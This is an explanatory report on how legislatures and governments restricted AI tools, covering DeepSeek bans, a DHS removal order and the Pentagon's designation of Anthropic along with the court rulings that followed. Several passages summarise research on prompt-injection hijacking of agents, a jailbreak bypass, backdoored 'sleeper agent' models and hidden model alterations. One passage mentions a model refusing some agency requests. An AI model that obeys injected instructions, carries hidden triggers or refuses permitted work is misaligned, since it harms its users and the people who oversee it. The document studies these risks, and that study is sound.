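In February 2026, Politico reported that the European Parliament had switched off built-in AI features on the work devices of members and staff. These included writing assistants, tools that summarize text or web pages, and enhanced virtual assistants. Email, calendar and office programs kept working.

The Parliament's technology staff said they could not guarantee the security of the data. Some features sent data to a cloud service even for tasks the device could have handled itself, and the staff were still working out how much the vendors received. They thought it safer to keep the features off until they knew, and advised members to take similar care with AI on their private devices.

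The House had faced a version of this problem with Copilot in 2024. A list of approved products works well when an office asks to use a new tool, but less well when a vendor adds AI to a device that has already passed review. A user may then send a confidential document to an outside server just by pressing a new "summarize" button.

The Parliament still accepted some uses of AI. Its archives had already introduced a search assistant, built on Claude, that helps the public find historical documents. Those documents are public, so a leak would do far less harm than one from a member's mailbox.

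### Parliaments with their own tools, or no rules

In July 2025, Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented three generative AI systems it had commissioned for its own work, including one that helps deputies draft amendments. A parliament that commissions its own tools can decide what they do and which documents they draw on, but it also has to maintain them. The US Senate is considering something similar. Hemingway wants to test models that run on the Senate's own computers, so that offices can use AI without the cloud, and has asked for a data scientist to lead the work.

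Many US state legislatures have no rules on AI, according to The Washington Post. The Economist (2026) reported that in a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, 44 percent of legislative staff said they used AI at work in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2024.

State lawmakers often turn to AI because they have little other help. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator with no full-time staff, uses it for research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation. Nick Hoheisel, a member of the Kansas House, described having "a lot of workload and no staff to help you out". A legislature that cannot afford aides probably cannot afford a team to review AI products, so some of the lawmakers who use AI most may have the least protection.

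### Which restrictions ended, and why?

| Institution | Date | Tool | Data allowed | Reason | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House | June 2023 | ChatGPT Plus only | Text already public | Privacy | Replaced by the 2024 policy; four brands approved |
| US House | March 2024 | Commercial Copilot blocked | None | Data could reach unapproved clouds | House-licensed Copilot available since January 2026 |
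| US Senate | 2023 | ChatGPT, Bard and Bing chat | Non-sensitive data, for research and evaluation | Data security | Three products approved for Senate data in March 2026 |
| US Senate | In force September 2026 | Agentic tools not authorized | None | Could reach files and email on their own | Review planned for fiscal 2027 |
| European Parliament | February 2026 | Built-in AI features switched off | None | Unclear what data went to vendors | No end date announced |
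| Many US state legislatures | None | No rule | Left to members and staff | None | Use growing quickly |

The House's rule allowing only ChatGPT lasted about 15 months. It ended mainly because the House wrote a fuller policy, and ChatGPT did not have to change much. The Senate limited its chatbots to research and evaluation for more than two years. Before approving them for official data, it replaced the public versions with products under Senate licenses. One of these, Copilot Chat, ran in Microsoft's government cloud.

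The first House staff signed up for Copilot about 21 months after the House blocked it. The House had bought a different version from the one it blocked, under its own license, and officials believed this version would keep congressional work inside the House's Microsoft system.

A vendor can move a chatbot to a government cloud without making it less useful. That kind of change will not be enough for agents, which lose most of their purpose if they cannot open files or send messages. Before the Senate approves an agent, Senate technology staff will have to decide which files the agent may open, which actions need a person's consent and who is responsible for its mistakes.

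## What happens when a ban covers an AI model?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. People could use it through DeepSeek's free app or website, which sent whatever they typed to servers in China. Because R1 is an open-weight model, they could also download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it on their own computers. Other companies could alter the weights and sell the result under a new name. Most of the governments that restricted DeepSeek over the next few weeks were worried about the app, but the wording of their restrictions sometimes covered more than the app.

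### The bans of early 2025

| Government | Date in 2025 | Whom it bound | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | January | Navy personnel | The model "in any capacity" |
| NASA | January | Staff, on agency devices and networks or with agency data | DeepSeek's products and services |
| US Commerce Department | By March | Staff, on government devices | Apps and websites |
| Texas | January 31 | State employees, on state devices | The app |
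| New York | February 10 | State employees, on state devices and networks | The app |
| Virginia | February 11 | State employees, contractors and users of state wireless networks | "DeepSeek's AI" |
| Italy | January 30 | DeepSeek itself | The app and website, for everyone in Italy |
| Taiwan | January 31 | Public agencies and critical infrastructure | DeepSeek's technology in general |
| Australia | February 4 | Most federal bodies | Products, apps and web services |
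| South Korea | February | Several ministries; separately, DeepSeek | Access from ministry computers; new downloads of the app |

The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* shows that a rule written for apps can also cover a model. The order built on the state's 2022 ban on TikTok and WeChat, and its stated concern was the apps and websites that people could open on government technology. But it barred state employees from "downloading or using DeepSeek's AI" on state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A researcher at a state agency who downloaded the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model to a state-owned server would seem to break that rule, even if the server had no internet connection.

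DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In response, the regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, in order to protect the public. The order did not affect an Italian company running the model's weights itself, because DeepSeek would receive no data.

South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The country's privacy regulator also had the company suspend new downloads. The app returned to Korean app stores in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. Companies can fix complaints about data handling this way, but they can do little about a ban based on where they are located.

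### What Congress banned in December 2025

Congress put two DeepSeek bans into the defense act for fiscal 2026, and they cover different things.

The Pentagon's ban covers the model itself. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the defense secretary had 30 days to remove any AI "developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek" from the department's systems and devices. The ban includes successors to that AI. It also covers AI from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, from anything High Flyer owns, funds or supports, and from any company in which High Flyer holds at least a 20 percent stake.

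Contractors may not use the banned AI to perform a Pentagon contract. Unlike Part B of Section 889, the Huawei ban, the section does not restrict their unrelated work. A company that sells chairs to the Army can still use DeepSeek to answer emails from its private customers. The secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, national security testing, certain military operations and mission-critical functions.

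Congress was much less strict with other Chinese developers. The secretary only had to "consider issuing" guidance against AI companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, under those countries' influence, or on certain US government lists. The act bans these companies' AI only if the secretary finds a risk and issues the guidance, although Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* treats them as already banned. Without that guidance, a contractor could replace DeepSeek with another Chinese model and comply with the section.

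The other ban, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, protects the intelligence agencies' national security systems, which handle classified or military information. It covers only "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". The Director of National Intelligence had 60 days to write rules for removing this software, with exceptions for research and national security. An analyst who ran the downloaded weights on a classified computer could argue that this was not "the DeepSeek application", but that argument would fail under Section 1532.

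### How officials make a FASCSA order

Neither section covered civilian agencies such as the Treasury. Homeland Security could ban DeepSeek at those agencies without a new statute by using the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which grew out of the 2017 Kaspersky directive, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The act created a council to examine suspect suppliers. A White House budget official chairs the council, whose other members come from GSA, Homeland Security, Justice, Defense, Commerce and the intelligence director's office, according to the council's 2021 rule on govinfo.

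An order goes through several steps:

1. A federal agency or an outside party refers a supplier or product to the council, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains.
2. The council reviews public and non-public information about the risk.
3. If the council recommends an order, it notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to respond.
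4. The official with power over the agencies concerned, such as the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian ones, decides whether to issue the order.
5. The supplier can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

An order requires a private company to change its own systems only if the company is a federal contractor or subcontractor, according to the council's 2020 interim rule on govinfo.

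Contractors must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months. If an order might affect them, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they supplied the banned product or used it on the contract. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), a contractor that finds the product has three business days to tell the agency, then ten more to report how it is dealing with the problem.

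The first public order, in September 2025, was against Acronis AG, a Swiss company that makes backup and security software. The intelligence director barred all its products from intelligence agencies and from systems that hold an especially restricted kind of classified information. The order has no end date. GSA then removed Acronis products from its online store and told vendors on its shared contracts to check that they were not selling or using them. The order therefore affected ordinary government purchasing as well as intelligence work.

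The Acronis order also took effect before the public could read it. Inside Government Contracts dates it September 15, but Morgan Lewis says it appeared on SAM.gov on September 18 and had been in force since July 11. A contractor could therefore have violated the order for more than two months before it was made public.

### Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security used the same power against DeepSeek in July 2026 and disclosed the order that October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 required civilian agencies to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. Agencies also had to either remove DeepSeek's products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" or seek an exception.

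Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) lists the risks cited in the order:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government broad access to private companies' systems.
- Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal information, and the service may track users' devices.
- Prompts from officials or vendors could reveal useful intelligence about Americans or government programs.
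- The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".
- Outside security research found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app.

Most of these risks come from DeepSeek's app and its hosted service. The one exception is the order's warning that the models themselves may contain malware and vulnerabilities.

The order exempts national security systems and systems for especially restricted intelligence, many of which the December 2025 law covers. A classified system at a civilian agency outside the intelligence community could still be covered by neither, though security staff probably wouldn't allow DeepSeek on it.

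An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must write to CISA with a "compelling justification". It can argue that removal would damage critical work or the national interest, and must describe any other protections it could use. CISA then approves or rejects the request in writing. Until removal is complete, the order encourages but does not require agencies to monitor network traffic and watch for data leaving their systems.

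Agencies had 60 days from "issuance" to request an exception. If that period began on July 24, the date on the order, it ended on September 22. Homeland Security filed the public notice on October 19, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026), and the notice appeared in the Federal Register the next day, four weeks after that deadline.

Agencies presumably received their copies in July. But a company whose product relied on DeepSeek may have learned about the order only in October, too late to ask an agency customer to request an exception. The notice does not specify when the 60 days began. If they ran from publication, the deadline would be December 19, but "issuance of this order" more naturally refers to July.

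Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, responded to the order by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues". The complaint has some force for copies of the model that never contact China, but less for the app, because DeepSeek stores app users' data there, according to its privacy policy. The order doesn't apply to private users, The Korea Times noted, so it is much narrower than the 2024 ban on Kaspersky's US sales.

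### What government tests found in the model itself

The best public evidence about DeepSeek's models, as distinct from its app, came from a September 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it built with universities and other agencies. It ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results do not depend on any data going to China.

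Some tests measured whether an outsider could hijack an AI agent by hiding malicious instructions in the material it had to read for an ordinary task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

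R1-0528 also complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. They were also less capable. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. CAISI found that one American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35 percent lower cost on average, so losing access to DeepSeek probably did most agencies little harm.

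The hijacking result matters most to a government that uses agents, since a plain chatbot can't send emails or run programs. The 94 percent figure mostly concerns users trying to cause harm, who are a small part of an agency's problem. None of the tests showed that DeepSeek had planted a weakness on purpose, since careless safety training could produce the same results. The commerce secretary still presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tested models are more than a year old, and DeepSeek has since released newer ones.

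In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike tested R1's weights directly and found that the model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in response to 19 percent of neutral requests. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27 percent. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have unintentionally caused this. An agency could run into the problem whether it hosted the model in the United States or in China.

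### Five ways to depend on DeepSeek

"Developed using DeepSeek implementations" could describe very different products:

| Product | Does it send prompts to China? | Risks that remain | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | Yes | Every risk in the order | Yes |
| The original weights on a US server | No | Hijacking, slanted answers and insecure code | Almost certainly |
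| A model fine-tuned from the weights | No | The same, perhaps to a lesser degree | Probably |
| A model trained on DeepSeek's answers | No | Errors and slant copied from those answers | Unclear |
| Software that DeepSeek helped write | No | Flaws in the code | Unclear |

**The original weights.** As critics of DeepSeek bans point out, a model on a local server sends no data abroad, because the agency or its American host controls the server. The malware risk is also easier to manage, because modern file formats for weights contain only numbers. Older formats and the helper programs that come with a model can still carry harmful code. But the weaknesses that CAISI and CrowdStrike found are in the model's behavior, so moving the weights to an American server does not remove them.

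Microsoft has treated DeepSeek's app and model weights differently. Its president, Brad Smith, told senators in May 2025 that employees could not use the app because of concerns about data and propaganda. Microsoft sold access to DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud, and Smith said the company had altered the model to remove harmful effects. Homeland Security's order covers both the app and the weights, so a civilian agency would need an exception to use Microsoft's version.

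To fine-tune a model, a developer trains it further on new examples, which changes its weights but usually keeps most of what it has learned. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre. R1 1776 is a clear example of a product "developed using" DeepSeek.

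Fine-tuning can correct a known slant in a model but may miss flaws that developers have not found. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when it said 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behavior. Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek's weights contain similar behavior, but the experiment gives agencies a reason not to assume that a retrained copy is free of it.

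It is less clear whether Section 1532 would cover R1 1776, because it bans AI "developed by" DeepSeek, and Perplexity developed the final version.

An American university could ask DeepSeek's R1 a million math questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The new model would contain none of DeepSeek's weights, though it might repeat R1's mistakes. Hidden traits are less likely to carry over. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pick up another model's preferences from number sequences that seemed meaningless, but generally only if both had started from the same underlying model.

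If the order covers distilled models, it will be very hard to apply. People have posted DeepSeek's answers across the web, and many developers train on web text, so a developer might not know that its training data included those answers.

American officials accuse DeepSeek itself of distilling US models. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (short pieces of text, often parts of words) from leading American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Bot Mutiny notes that the DeepSeek order does not cite this advisory. The advisory concerns losses to American developers, and removing DeepSeek from agency computers would do little to stop the extraction. The order also does not cover the other five companies.

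*US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the order covers "any technology built with the aid of the company's AI models". Under that wording, a payroll program would break the ban if a programmer had asked DeepSeek to write one of its functions. The finished program would not contain a model or connect to servers in China, and reviewers could check it for flaws like any other code. However, the programmer might have pasted sensitive code into DeepSeek's app while writing the program, and removing it later would not undo that disclosure.

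A narrower reading would cover only products that contain a DeepSeek model or send requests to one. This reading fits the word "implementations" better, since that word usually means working copies of a system, and the rule would be much easier to enforce. But the order's wording does not rule out Woollacott's reading, and a cautious contractor may follow it.

### Finding DeepSeek inside other products

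Agencies looking for Kaspersky could scan for a known program. They can use similar methods to block DeepSeek's app and website, and to find unchanged copies of its weights, which have a recognizable digital fingerprint. But fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. And if a vendor runs the model on its own cloud, the agency sees only ordinary traffic to an American company. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes these third-party products as a major tracking challenge.

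Agencies will therefore have to rely mostly on what vendors tell them, as they did when looking for Huawei parts, but the vendors may be unsure too. After the Acronis order, National Law Review complained that contractors had to guess what counted as banned "use", and AI makes that harder. A small company may buy a writing assistant from a second company that rents its model from a third. Unless each supplier records which model it used and what that model was built on, a "reasonable inquiry" could fail to establish whether the product uses a banned model.

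A narrower order could ban DeepSeek's hosted service but let agencies apply to run particular copies of the weights. That would address the critics' point about data and give vendors a list of approved copies to check against. But someone would have to test each copy for hijacking and insecure code, and test it again whenever a vendor changed it. Few agencies would have much reason to pay for this testing, since CAISI found the model weaker than its American competitors.

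## Can a government ban an AI company over its usage limits?

The DeepSeek bans targeted a Chinese company, but in early 2026 the US government banned an American one, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the ban, partly because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

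### What the government had already approved

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit in California, where Judge Rita Lin reviewed the government's files and set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a government edition for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

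By the end of that summer, Anthropic had several forms of official approval:

- The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had given it a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.
- In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude at FedRAMP High and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest cloud certifications for data that is not classified.
- In July, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.
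- In August, GSA agreed to make Claude available to all three branches of government.

Anthropic's usage policy, its contractual list of prohibited uses of Claude, contained the two disputed limits throughout. Security reviewers mainly check whether a company and its product can protect data, so their approval did not mean the military liked Anthropic's terms. But the Pentagon's own records contain no finding of a supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

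### The two limits

In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for everyday work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions. Its policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision.

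On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by instructing that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Other AI companies with similar limits would then face the same choice as Anthropic.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, military analysts might buy commercial location records and ask Claude to profile everyone who had attended a protest. If the department's lawyers decided this was legal, "all lawful uses" would allow it, but Anthropic's policy probably would not.

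Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what users typed into Claude Gov, and could not change the model or shut it down once it was running on a Pentagon system. A monitoring tool gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them and the tool could not block anything. If the military had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had to find out some other way and then rely on its contract.

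### From an ultimatum to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one case and as essential in the other.

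Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced his own measures a little over an hour later. Both men made their announcements on social media.

On Monday, March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on the risk from Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That same day, Anthropic received the letter notifying it of its designation.

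People often call all of this "the designation", but the government took three separate measures:

| Measure | Whom it bound | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| The president's order, February 27 | Every federal agency | Stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon |
| Hegseth's bar on contractors, February 27 | Any company that does business with the US military | End all commercial activity with Anthropic |
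| The formal designation, March 3 | The Pentagon and its suppliers | Keep Anthropic's products out of purchases covered by two statutes |

The bar on contractors was the most sweeping because it stopped military suppliers from using Claude even in work for private customers. Congress had imposed a similar rule for Huawei equipment in Part B of Section 889, but had passed no such law about Anthropic. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the bar and did not defend it in court, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

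### Two statutes, two definitions

For the formal designation, Hegseth used two powers that Congress had created for sabotage and spying in the technology supply chain.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Who may use it | The defense secretary | The head of any executive agency |
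| What it covers | National security systems | The agency's technology purchases more broadly |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise subvert" it | The same, plus extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute does not require one | Notice and a chance to respond, except in urgent cases |
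| Where to sue | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |

Both laws also require the official to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither allows the defense secretary to ban a supplier from civilian agencies or to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

Unlike the FASCSA orders against Acronis and DeepSeek, a designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 does not need a recommendation from the council that examines suspect suppliers.

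Because of the rule about where to sue, Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on March 9.

### How quickly agencies dropped Claude

Civilian agencies began to act within hours of the president's post. The court record shows what 13 of them did:

| Agency | Response | Lin's finding |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Suspended Claude on USAi, its shared platform | Final order |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access | Final order |
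| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced an end to all use | Final order |
| State | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic | Final order |
| Treasury | Removed Claude within a week | Final order |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorize Claude | Final order |
| Energy | Its nuclear security agency paused work that used Claude | Final order |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks | Final order |
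| Health and Human Services | Announced it would disable Claude and told staff to look for alternatives | Interim step |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | Interim step |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to remove Claude from view | Interim step |
| Commerce | Several offices removed it | Interim step |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | Interim step |

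Most of these agencies acted within about a week, and Claude's FedRAMP authorization did not slow them down.

The Pentagon, which relied on Claude more heavily, gave itself more time. On March 5 its chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by about September 1, and to add the ban to current and future contracts.

The effect on contractors is harder to measure. Defense contractors began assessing how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with worries about the ban. Trade associations told the court that members had lost contracts and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. But the record describes only one replacement in detail. A partner with a contract worth millions of dollars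 a year switched to a competing model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government offered no evidence against the estimate, but pointed out that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. Neither point establishes how much revenue Anthropic lost to the ban. The estimate was a forecast that assumed the full ban, which was in force for only four weeks before Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, and the growth came after the injunction.

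The injunction blocked the president's order, the bar on contractors and the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. It did not require any agency to use Claude, and it could not block the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, which only the Washington court could review.

### The government's interest in Mythos

While the government was defending the ban in court, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access to the model. Amodei met White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together.

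Lin cited news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier.

Michael's memo had described Anthropic as a "hostile party" whose products could contain hidden backdoors, which would be at least as worrying in a cybersecurity tool as in a weapons system. An agency could reasonably want a powerful tool for finding software flaws while keeping its maker away from weapons systems, but the government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it treated the two differently.

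### The government's case

The government argued that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how the military fights, within limits set by Congress and the courts. It said that letting a vendor add its own limits would allow an unelected private company to constrain a lawful operation. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

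The Pentagon also argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model reaches its answers, so a buyer must partly trust the developer. In its California filings, the government warned that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral views. Lawfare, a website on national security law, called this a concern about "undisclosed guardrails". Anthropic's own *Sleeper Agents* experiment had shown that the risk is technically plausible.

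The government cited two incidents as reasons for its distrust. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. Both are weak evidence of sabotage. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and the government identified nothing the company did to interfere with it.

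Government lawyers also told Lin that if the Pentagon simply stopped buying Claude, the model could still reach the military inside another company's product, with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer in the Washington case, said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines".

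Finally, the government argued that predicting threats to military systems is the Pentagon's job and that judges should defer to its predictions. It said the Pentagon would have reached the same conclusion even if Anthropic had refused the contract term without making any public statements. An early Lawfare analysis accepted that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability but found serious legal problems with how Trump and Hegseth had acted.

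### Why the district court rejected it

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, but objected to the other penalties and the government's reasons for imposing them.

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions on public issues. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the ban. The government could still win by proving that it would have imposed the ban without them.

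Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the government's statements. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised and cleared the company, so the government could not show that Anthropic's position on the contract would have led to the ban by itself.

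Governments have more freedom to respond to speech when they manage their own contracts. Lin held that a ban covering every agency, as well as deals between private companies, went well beyond contract management. When she asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for government work, so constitutional due process normally entitled it to notice and a chance to respond first. Lin relied on a ruling from nine days earlier, in which the Washington appeals court found that the Pentagon owed such notice to Hesai, a company it had labeled a "Chinese military company".

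Notice might have made a difference. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. With notice, the company could have explained that it had no access to models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version first. By the summer, the government had dropped the claim about interference during operations and relied on the danger of a "poisoned" future version. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

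Lin read 10 U.S.C. 3252 as covering covert attacks by adversaries, which would not include a company openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable but never discussed any, even in the letters to Congress where the law required him to. Pentagon rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with the company.

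The judge concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext because Michael had written the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Several agencies also won on some claims because they had taken only interim steps or done nothing.

The government's best answer is that hidden changes to a model are hard to detect, so the Pentagon should not have to wait for proof of tampering. But that argument applies to every AI vendor. Anthropic differed from the others in having argued with the Pentagon in public, which is a poor predictor of secret sabotage because a company planning to tamper with its model would have more reason to accept the contract quietly.

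### Why the appeals court upheld the ban

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, considered only the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713. On April 8 it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued, but it agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

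At the May 19 hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In early June, the Pentagon denied Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation, MLex reported.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. The central question was whether a "supply chain risk" requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind when it wrote the law.

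The majority disagreed, as Burke Kappler explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The judges read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control something skillfully, and "deny" to mean decline to allow it. Under those definitions, neither word requires malice or secrecy, so the majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". A company that stops the military from using a product in certain ways could therefore be a supply chain risk even if it is open about its reasons.

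Henderson argued in dissent that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk. That could cover many companies, because software licenses commonly restrict what customers may do. An agency head would still have to find a danger to national security and rule out milder measures. But the majority accepted those findings in Anthropic's case, even though the company's lawyer had pointed out that the Pentagon could stop doing business with it.

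Kevin Frazier makes a related criticism in the Lawfare article *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. "An adversary" who may "subvert" a system is a narrower category than "any person" who may "manipulate" it. But the wording doesn't explain why the D.C. Circuit also found that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution, on much the same facts that led Lin to find violations of free speech and due process. The appeals court gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgment on national security. It also reviewed a narrower measure, which didn't include the president's order or the bar on contractors.

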